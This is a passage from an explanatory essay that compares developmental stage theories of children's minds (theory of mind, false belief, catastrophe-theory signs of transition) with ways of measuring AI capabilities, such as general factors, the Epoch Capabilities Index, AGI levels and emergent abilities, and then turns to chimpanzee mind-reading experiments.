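Wellman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, links the difference to how parents talk to their children, with Chinese parents talking more about knowing and American parents more about thinking. This would explain the difference in order, but it is hard to prove because the countries differ in many other ways. Deaf children in the United States and Australia follow the same order as hearing children there. Those with hearing parents reach the steps much later, often in adolescence, because they miss much of what people around them say about thoughts and feelings. Experience can therefore affect the pace of development in one case and the order in another.

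Children in Beijing came to understand knowledge and belief in a different order, so that order is not true by definition. Understanding false belief comes after both more consistently across these cultures. But if the order of some steps depends on what children hear, it gives us little reason to expect the same order in a language model, which learns from very different language.

Children might also pass the fourth task without understanding beliefs. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* describes a simpler kind of reasoning, in which the child thinks that Sally doesn't know where the marble is because she didn't see it moved, and so will look in the wrong place. With only two places to look, the basket is the only wrong one, so the child passes. Adding a third, empty container separates the two kinds of reasoning, because a child who expects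 only that Sally will look in the wrong place has no reason to choose the basket over the extra container.

Some evidence does support unity at this age. As *Developmental Unity of False Belief Understanding Across Cultures* explains, children of about four begin to understand that beliefs can be false and that they depend on how a person thinks of a thing. For example, someone may know that the man at the door is the postman without knowing that he is Anna's father. Earlier studies, mostly of children from cities in wealthy countries, found that these two insights emerge together. Since neither insight is by definition part of the other, their shared timing is evidence for one underlying change, though only in how children understand beliefs.

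### One's own mind and other people's

Hintze's order puts understanding others before understanding oneself. Psychologists have tested something similar with a crayon box that turns out to contain candles. After the box is opened, the experimenter asks the child what another person will think is inside, and what the child thought was inside before looking. Many three-year-olds answer "candles" to both questions, as if they had never expected crayons.

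Some theorists hold that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their position, which suggests that children should understand their own minds first. Others think that children develop one general theory of how minds work and apply it to everybody, so questions about their own minds and other people's should become easier at the same time. In 2001, Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of more than 50 studies. Children's performance did not differ significantly between questions about their own false beliefs and questions about other people's, which favoured the second view.

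Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, used more data and found a small difference between how children understand their own beliefs and other people's. He analysed 91 papers and datasets, then data from more than 1,200 children tested in a single laboratory. Three-year-olds did somewhat better on their own past beliefs, while older children did better on other people's. Accounting for this change with age improved the statistical prediction of performance by only about one percentage point, so the results do not support a fixed order in which one kind of understanding appears before the other.

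Sobel cites research in which children of two and three were more likely to say that they did not know something than to point out that somebody else did not know it. Children therefore seem to recognise their own ignorance before other people's. But Michael Rohwer, Daniela Kloo and Josef Perner found in 2012 that some ignorance is surprisingly hard for children to recognise in themselves. When children had no idea what was in a box, even three-year-olds said that they didn't know. But when the experimenter showed them two objects and hid one in the box without letting them see which, only children older than about five reliably admitted that they didn't know which object it was.

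Younger children may have judged by whether a likely answer came to mind. Whatever the reason, a child can recognise complete ignorance but not partial ignorance. "Self-awareness" covers abilities that appear years apart, so even for children there is no single answer to whether it comes before or after theory of mind.

### False belief in infants

Children begin to pass the standard false-belief task at about four, but the task requires them to follow a story and answer a question. If infants could already represent false beliefs, those demands would explain why children pass so late, and false belief would no longer belong near the end of the sequence. Two methods test infants without language. One measures whether they look longer at an event that should surprise them. The other uses a camera to record where they look just before somebody acts, on the assumption that they look where they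 expect the action to happen.

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched in a place that did not match her false belief. Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in advance towards the place where a person with a false belief would search. For a time, many psychologists thought that children might understand false beliefs long before they could show it in words.

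Later attempts to replicate these findings mostly failed or gave mixed results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found no sign in 18-month-olds' looking times that they clearly predicted what a person with a false belief would do, but fully replicated evidence that two-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed replications using advance looking, one with 48 children and one with another 78. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) used four measures with 66 two-year-olds. Neither advance looking nor a task that involved communicating with an adult reproduced the earlier results, but looking times and pupil size did show some sensitivity to actions that conflicted with a person's belief. In a large replication by Kaltefleiter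 (2022), children did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in the other.

*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) tested 160 toddlers with the original study's films, and two of the original researchers worked on it. Even when the toddlers did not need to consider a false belief, only about half looked ahead to the right place. The films therefore could not provide much evidence for or against an understanding of false belief, which makes the failed replication hard to interpret.

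*Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply to Baillargeon and other defenders of the early findings, called for a large joint study instead of further argument over old results. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) have since reported such a study in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. The team, which included Baillargeon, showed new films of a hide-and-seek game to 703 adults and 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months old in many laboratories. They began with something simpler than false belief, testing whether viewers expect different behaviour from someone who knows where to look and someone who does not. Adults did, but toddlers did not show the predicted distinction between knowledge and ignorance. The toddlers could predict actions from goals, so the films worked at that level.

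In her doctoral thesis, Zimmer reports that the toddlers looked towards the expected place when the person knew where to search. They looked there even more when the person did not know, although they should have had no preference. She suspects that the films partly caused this result, because other studies have found that children of this age take account of what people know. The toddlers may therefore have more ability than they showed. Even so, the results are weak evidence that infants understand false beliefs, and according to the encyclopedia, most researchers still think children first understand them in the preschool years.

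### What a real transition would look like

Piaget's defenders can accept much of this evidence. Piaget never claimed that all the abilities of a stage appear at once, and he reported many gaps himself. In his account, children understand conservation of number at six or seven, of amount at eight and of weight at ten. He called a gap between tasks that should need the same mental structure a *décalage*. Gelman and Baillargeon therefore did not treat weak correlations as a refutation. But if a theory allows gaps of any length and does not predict where they will occur, no correlation could count against it. Such a theory also gives us no reason to expect that a child who passes one task will pass the next.

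Some orders have also held up well. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, report that children first learn that reshaping a lump of clay does not change its amount, then that its weight stays the same, and finally that it still displaces as much water. They gave up stages in the strong sense, but thought that there were probably periods when children reorganise their thinking in many areas. They proposed detecting such periods by looking for a spurt in performance or a temporary drop in its stability. Fang and Fang (1999), in *A Longitudinal Study on Concrete Operational Thinking in School Children*, tested 80 children at seven, nine and twelve and found development partly stage-like, with décalages and differences between individuals.

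Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar made this idea more exact in 1992 with catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about gradual causes that produce sudden changes. Its best-known model has two such causes. Let x stand for a child's performance, r for readiness to think in a new way, and b for a second influence that determines whether the change is smooth or abrupt. Performance settles at a low point of the curve

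V(x) = x⁴ + bx² − rx

much as a ball settles in a valley. If b is zero or positive, there is only one valley, and it moves smoothly as r increases. If b is negative, there are two valleys while r is between −0.5443(−b)^1.5 and +0.5443(−b)^1.5, as the American Mathematical Society (2000) explains in its account of the model.

When b = −1, the ball stays in the lower valley as r rises, until r passes about 0.54. That valley then vanishes, and x jumps from about −0.41 to about 0.82. If r falls again, the ball stays in the upper valley until r drops below about −0.54. Between the valleys is a peak where the ball cannot rest. Christopher Zeeman illustrated this in Scientific American (1976) with a dog that is equally angry and frightened. The dog is likely to attack or retreat, and least likely to do something in between.

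Van der Maas and Molenaar took eight signs of a real transition from this theory:

| Sign | What to look for in children |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Performance improves sharply within a short time |
| Two clusters | Most scores are either low or high |
| Inaccessible middle | Children do not settle at an intermediate level |
| Hysteresis | Children switch at one point as problems get easier and at another as they get harder |
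| Divergence | Children who start almost alike end up far apart |
| Unusual variation | Answers become less consistent near the change |
| Strong response | A small disturbance, such as a hint, has a large effect |
| Slow recovery | Performance takes longer to settle after a disturbance |

The last three signs occur because a valley becomes shallow before it vanishes, so the ball moves easily and returns slowly. Brainerd demanded evidence for a stage beyond the behaviour that defines it. These signs meet part of that demand, because hysteresis and slow recovery are not part of what it means to pass a conservation test.

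The eight signs of a transition are not equally convincing. Two clusters of scores are weak evidence on their own, because scoring children only as passing or failing always produces them, and mixing five-year-olds with eight-year-olds in one sample may too. Hysteresis, in which the switching point depends on the direction in which the problems change, is better evidence because steady improvement alone would not produce it. But even all eight signs on one task would establish a transition only on that task.

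Studies that follow children closely as they learn find some sudden changes, but gradual ones are more common. *Learning in Waves* (Bower, 2001) describes research by Martha Alibali in which children of about nine learned to solve problems such as 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4. Most improved haltingly and sometimes went back to older methods. Abrupt changes occurred mainly in children who had started with only one or two strategies and then learned to add the two numbers that appear on only one side (here, 3 and 5). These children did much worse than the gradual learners on new problems with multiplication, so their sudden success probably came from learning a procedure for one type of problem.

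## Whether AI abilities line up on one scale

Psychologists asked whether children's abilities appear in one order, whether they appear together, and whether they appear suddenly. Researchers can ask the same questions about AI with much better data, because they have tested hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring).

### The general factor

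AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which supports the idea of a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them, far above the 0.28 that Tuddenham found between two of Piaget's tasks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

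Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he explained this by a single general intelligence, *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a corresponding factor in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The usual method, principal component analysis, works like this:

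1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that hard and easy benchmarks count equally.
3. Compute the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component, or general factor.
5. Work out how much of the total variation in the table this one sum accounts for.

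If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the answer to step 5 is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The first principal component accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in scores on five unrelated benchmarks, and 77 per cent if the five correlate with one another at 0.71. A large general factor therefore mostly restates high correlations without explaining them.

Krakauer's first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people. Studies of more models have found lower figures. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for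 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Whether AI abilities line up on one scale depends a good deal on the choice of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers vision, games and office work as well as maths and code, the first component captures only about half the variation. An early study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors across 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The average correlation between the tasks in that study was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicting results as a sign that the tests did not cover a wide enough range of abilities.

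### One number for each model

Epoch AI turns the general factor into a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it estimates the capability of each model (C) and the difficulty of each benchmark (D) together, from whatever results exist. Each benchmark also has a slope, a, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability:

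expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, scored a record 174, five points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

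A graded scale like this is useful in ways that the four types of AI are not. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks, and the index links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration in progress. The index also has margins of error, which let Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, whereas nobody can say how likely it is that a chatbot belongs to Hintze's second type rather than his third.

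The single number still hides differences between fields. Epoch AI also computes separate scores for particular fields, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for maths but 164 for software. Its software score was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1's, although Astra led overall at the time. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. Models built for one purpose can also score low overall despite being excellent at it.

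More importantly, the index measures little of what defines the ladder's upper half. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the index's five groups of benchmarks as coding, maths, agentic tasks (those that require a series of actions), knowledge and writing. We can't tell from a score of 174 how well a model represents other minds or itself.

### Why a common factor is not a common cause

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations even between unrelated abilities. Psychologists would get the same effect by testing toddlers and teenagers together. Epoch AI warns that results on one of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

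Krakauer estimated the size of this effect. Release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variation on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If the two benchmarks had nothing but release date in common, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58. But release date explains only part of the correlation, because after he subtracted the trend from all five benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.71 and the general factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation.

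Controlling for release date still leaves differences in model size. OpenAI released two smaller versions of GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-5 itself, and they score 146 and 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Companies also train their models on much the same text and try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. Any of these factors could make scores rise together even if no single ability underlies them.

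Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when the underlying skills are independent. Suppose there are ten such skills, equally variable, and a score on each of five tests is the sum of eight of them. Each test leaves out two skills that all the others include, so any two tests share six skills and correlate at 6/8, or 0.75. By the formula above, the general factor accounts for 80 per cent of the variation, even though the example includes no general ability. Han van der Maas later offered another explanation, in which separate abilities become correlated because each helps the others to grow.

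Epoch AI describes two possibilities for language models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A weak second component in Epoch AI's data favours the contingent world, though it was only borderline significant and Epoch AI does not regard it as strong evidence. This component separates models that are good at computer use and office tasks from those that are better at vision and hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar investment in maths its models were not exceptional there.

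Krakauer argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the general factor. After removing it from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly arithmetic, because the benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor. What remains of a model's five scores must therefore add up to about zero, and five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −1/4. The two clearly positive correlations, between competition maths and hard science (0.59) and between school maths and writing code (0.53), are more informative. But they come from only 19 models, and the most recent group in Krakauer's analysis of changes over time contained only four.

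A common factor also does not put abilities in order. A high correlation between memory and theory of mind could not show which comes first, because correlation is symmetrical. Epoch AI's index ranks benchmarks by difficulty, but the ranking depends on which tests are chosen, as the order of children's abilities did. Theory of mind would come before memory if it were tested with an easy false-belief story and memory were tested with a hard task.

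Even when two benchmarks are fixed, which one is easier can depend on the model's capability. Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 140 and slope 0.3, and benchmark B has difficulty 145 and slope 0.1. A model with capability 120 should do better on B, scoring 8 per cent there and almost nothing on A, while a model with capability 150 should do better on A, scoring 95 per cent there and 62 per cent on B.

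### Uneven profiles

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared models with a well-educated adult across ten areas. They took the areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results, and gave each area ten points:

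| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in maths and none for storing new memories. Its reasoning score included both available points for theory of mind. In one sample question, Mary carries a can of mouldy crisps to the supermarket checkout, and the test-taker has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

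A ladder that required lasting memory before an understanding of others would therefore have put GPT-5's abilities in the wrong order. This result doesn't contradict Hintze's ladder, because he required only limited memory, which a model gets from the current conversation. The theory-of-mind score also has a narrow basis. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the grading to human judgment, and a question about who knows what is easier than many questions about false belief.

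*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging scores across areas lets excellence in one hide a complete absence of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem with averaging and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

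In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other tests show how quickly a gap can close. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, requires a similar ability. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, examined how two leading models of spring 2026 failed at the games. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 99.9 per cent.

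That figure depends on the software the model plays through. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for the provider. Changing a task had a similarly large effect on the age at which children seemed to understand another person's view. A low score may show only that the usual test setup does not suit the model.

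Memory is harder to assess. Many products now save notes from earlier conversations and add them to the text the model reads. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs and searches of stored documents as "capability contortions", which use a strength to compensate for a weakness. Such a workaround may be enough for a customer who wants an assistant to remember an address, but it matters for predicting where the system will fail, since the system can use only the notes its software finds.

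Models with high scores can still fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

### Tests from the nursery

The most direct comparison with Piaget comes from giving models the tests that psychologists give to children. In 2023, Eliza Kosoy and colleagues gave such tests to LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Its answers resembled children's on questions of social understanding, but were very different on objects, theory of mind and especially cause and effect. Infants learn about objects long before they can discuss other people's feelings. LaMDA had learned from text, in which people discuss feelings at length and seldom mention that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a sofa.

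*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) describes a larger test for models that handle both images and text. Its 1,503 questions test 12 abilities, arranged by Piaget's stages. The sensorimotor questions cover, for instance, whether a hidden object still exists, while the concrete-operational ones cover conservation and taking another person's perspective. The more than 200 models tested tended to do worse on abilities that children acquire early than on later ones, and performance on the early abilities also improved less with model size.

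Some of these failures may come from misreading images. A model that misjudges which glass holds more water may understand conservation but misread the picture. GPT-5 got full marks in maths but no points for visual reasoning, which includes tasks such as mentally rotating a shape. As with children, the remedy is to test each ability in several ways, which for AI models should include some that need no pictures.

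Newer models may well pass the questions that these models failed, but that would not show that the abilities have to appear in a fixed order. If some model had the later ability and lacked the earlier one, then the earlier one was not a precondition. Results from 2023 and 2024 therefore remain relevant to claims about a necessary order, although they are weak evidence of how capable AI is now.

### Sudden abilities

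In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected many examples, including arithmetic problems on which accuracy stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose steeply at a certain size. No one could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from the smaller models. This looked like the kind of leap that stage theories describe.

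Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the scoring often produced the leap. Suppose the answer to a problem has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and its errors are independent. An examiner who gives credit only for a perfect answer sees this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Perfect answers |
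|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

The model improves by one digit at every step, but almost two-thirds of the rise in perfect answers comes at the last step. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT-3 models according to how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden rise became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable score.

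The reply did not show that every improvement is gradual. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even under continuous scoring, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model predicted text well enough. A sharp rise in perfect answers also matters to anyone who needs the whole sum to be correct, but the finer score is better for deciding whether something inside the model has changed abruptly.

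Tests of theory of mind are especially likely to make a small change look like a new ability because they often depend on one word. For example, the probability that a model gives to "basket" in the Sally-Anne story might rise from 45 to 55 per cent between two versions. If the software always picks the likelier of two words, the model goes from failing to passing, and a chart of passes would show a new ability.

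Overall AI progress has sped up, but with no obvious leap. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about six points a year among models that answer directly, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which write out their working first. Reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Because the index averages dozens of benchmarks, it would smooth out a jump on any one of them, so particular abilities could have changed suddenly. But the lack of an obvious overall leap is evidence against the idea that AI as a whole moves from one stage to the next.

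### Levels and profiles

The "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, grade how well a system performs compared with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults |
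| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The proposal also separates narrow systems from general ones, according to the range of tasks they can do. *AGI Defined*, a summary of the proposal, notes that Morris and colleagues classed the large models of the time as "emerging AGI". They put Deep Blue at level 4 among narrow systems, whereas Hintze had put it at the bottom of his ladder. The two placements are compatible because the levels rank systems by their results, while Hintze's types are supposed to be kinds of mind.

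The order of the levels is true by definition, since anyone who outperforms 99 per cent of adults also outperforms 90 per cent. Brainerd's objection has little force here, because nobody presents the order as a discovery about how minds develop. Morris and colleagues deliberately left out consciousness and the processes behind a performance. The difficulty is in the general column, where a system has to reach a level on most tasks, so someone has to decide which tasks count.

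OpenAI's five levels, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, are closer to a ladder of types. In order, they are chatbots, reasoners, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. These are different jobs, and a system need not master them in order. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which sounds like the fourth level. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for office work, which belongs to the third. The levels may still reasonably describe what OpenAI planned to build next.

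Profiles avoid the question of order by reporting several abilities side by side. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton rejected the question of whether one species is more conscious than another and proposed five dimensions instead: richness of perception, richness of feeling, unity at a single time, continuity over time, and awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. An octopus might rank high on perception and low on unity, because much of its nervous system is in its arms. A crow might show the reverse on some dimensions, and there is no rule for adding them up.

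*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023) applies a related approach to AI. It draws 14 indicators from several scientific theories of consciousness. One is a limited "workspace" whose contents are available to the rest of the system, and another is a mechanism for telling reliable perceptions from noise. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but the number of indicators is not a score because they come from rival theories. Someone who accepts only one theory should ignore most of the list. The paper concludes that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, though it finds no obvious technical barrier to building a system that has the indicators.

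Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who include Morris, divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose to measure each against human performance. Many of the tests did not yet exist, so *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create them.

A profile misses any ability that its list of dimensions leaves out. Lists taken from human psychology leave out abilities that almost everyone has, because factor analysis finds abilities on which people differ. Almost every adult knows that a hidden object still exists, so tests of that knowledge produce no variation and no factor, and it is not a separate area among the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues used. The nursery tests suggest that machines may differ most from us in abilities of this kind.

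## How experiments on animal mind-reading were challenged

A profile of abilities is only as reliable as the tests used to build it. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Psychologists who study animals have argued since 1978 about whether theory-of-mind tests do this. Because a chimpanzee cannot explain its answers, researchers have to work out from its actions alone whether it was thinking about another's mind or only about how others behave.

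### Sarah and the videotapes

Premack and Woodruff (1978) worked with Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had learned a simple visual language and had taken laboratory tests for ten years. They showed her 30-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get out-of-reach bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another they lay outside the bars. The trainer paused the tape, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the man had to remove heavy cement blocks from a box in his way.

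Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah recognised what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They ruled out simple object matching, because the same objects appeared in every scene, but she might have been completing a familiar sequence, as a person can finish a well-known tune. To test this, they gave her problems without bananas, such as a man locked in a cage and a man shivering beside a heater that had gone out. She chose the key and the burning paper wick without a mistake. When they offered each object in three versions, for example an intact, a twisted and a broken key, she made one error in twelve choices. Sarah had never lit a heater, but she had often watched her trainers do it, so these results weaken the familiar-sequence explanation but do not rule it out.

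Another possibility was that Sarah imagined herself in the man's place and chose what she would do there. If so, her choices should not have depended on who the man was. Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems with her favourite trainer and with a man she showed no affection for, and offered her photographs of successes and of mishaps, such as the man lying under the cement blocks. She chose success eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer but only twice out of eight for the other man, so the man's identity clearly mattered. But if Sarah was choosing what she wanted to happen to each man, she was not predicting what he would do, and her choices are not evidence of what she thought he knew.

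In one test that did concern knowledge, a four-year-old girl and a woman faced the same six tasks, and Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each person. Premack and Woodruff could conclude little from this, because they realised afterwards that children of about four can do all six.

In commentaries printed with the article, the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman proposed a test of false belief instead. Harman imagined a chimpanzee watching as a second chimpanzee sees a banana put into one of two pots. Somebody moves the banana while the second chimpanzee is distracted, and the test is whether the first expects the second to reach into the original pot. Dennett thought small children at a Punch and Judy show already understand such a situation. They squeal when Punch is about to throw a box off a cliff, because they know Judy has escaped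 from it and Punch doesn't. Wimmer and Perner turned the idea into the false-belief task for children, but for decades apes failed the versions psychologists designed for them.

### Competing for food

Chimpanzees also did poorly at first on tests of simpler abilities. In the 1990s, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees begged for food from a person who faced them rather than one who had turned away. But they were just as likely to beg from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see them. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected the situation was too unnatural. Chimpanzees compete with their groupmates for food and have little reason to expect anyone to help them find it.

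Hare, Call and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), made pairs of chimpanzees compete for food. ("Conspecifics" are members of the same species.) A dominant and a subordinate animal waited on opposite sides of a room where an experimenter placed two pieces of food. The dominant took nearly all the food it could see. When a small barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate, subordinates went for that piece much more often than for food that both could see. The subordinate had a short head start, so it had to choose before the dominant could move. On some trials the dominant's door was also closed, so the subordinate could not base its choice on the dominant's behaviour.

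In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello also found that chimpanzees preferred hidden food, but only when they competed in certain spaces.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, went on to test whether a subordinate considers what its rival saw earlier. An experimenter placed a piece of fruit behind one of two cloth bags, on the subordinate's side. The subordinate always watched, but the dominant's view varied:

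- **Uninformed:** the dominant's door stayed shut.
- **Misinformed:** the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, but its door was shut when the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other.
- **Informed:** the dominant saw the fruit reach its final place. Both of the other conditions had a control of this kind.

In every condition, the subordinate saw the same two bags, fruit and closed door when it had to choose. Eight of the nine subordinates got more fruit when the rival was uninformed than when it was informed, and the ninth showed no difference. The comparison between misinformed and informed rivals gave the same result. When the rival was informed, some subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds and stared at the closed door.

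Hare and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. The subordinates did no better in later sessions, so they were probably not learning a trick during the experiment. They still went for the fruit when misinformed dominants had watched the hiding, which is evidence against the idea that a watching dominant looks threatening and makes them timid. In an earlier control, only the dominant could see where the food was, and subordinates chose between the two places at random. The dominant's stare therefore neither attracted them nor kept them away, as it might have if staring marked a place as the dominant's own.

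In a second experiment, one dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and a different dominant sometimes took its place before the contest. Subordinates got more fruit against the newcomer, which had not seen the hiding, so they kept track of which animal had been watching. In a third experiment, the experimenter hid two pieces of fruit, and the dominant saw where only one of them ended up. Subordinates should have preferred the other piece, but they showed no significant preference. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition.

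Even the successful experiments did not require an understanding of false belief. A subordinate can safely take the fruit if its rival doesn't know where the fruit is, whether or not the rival has a mistaken belief about it. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge, but saw no evidence yet that they understand false beliefs.

### The logical problem

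Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that experiments of this kind could not even show an understanding of seeing. Their objection, which philosophers call the logical problem, applies to any experiment in which the subject infers a mental state from something it can observe:

1. A chimpanzee cannot observe that a rival knows where food is. It has to infer this from a cue, such as the rival facing the food as the experimenter hides it.
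2. The inference is useful only if the chimpanzee also expects a rival that knows where food is to go and take it.
3. But a chimpanzee could connect the cue directly with the action, and expect a rival that was facing the food to take it.
4. Both ways of thinking lead to the same choice whenever the experimenter changes the cue.
5. The choice therefore cannot show whether the chimpanzee thought about what its rival knew.

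An explanation by direct links between cues and actions is a behaviour-rule account. The links may be innate or learned. Here is how it deals with the experiments of 2001:

| What happened | Thinking about minds | Following a behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant watched the hiding | It knows where the food is, so it will take it | It was facing the food, so it will take it |
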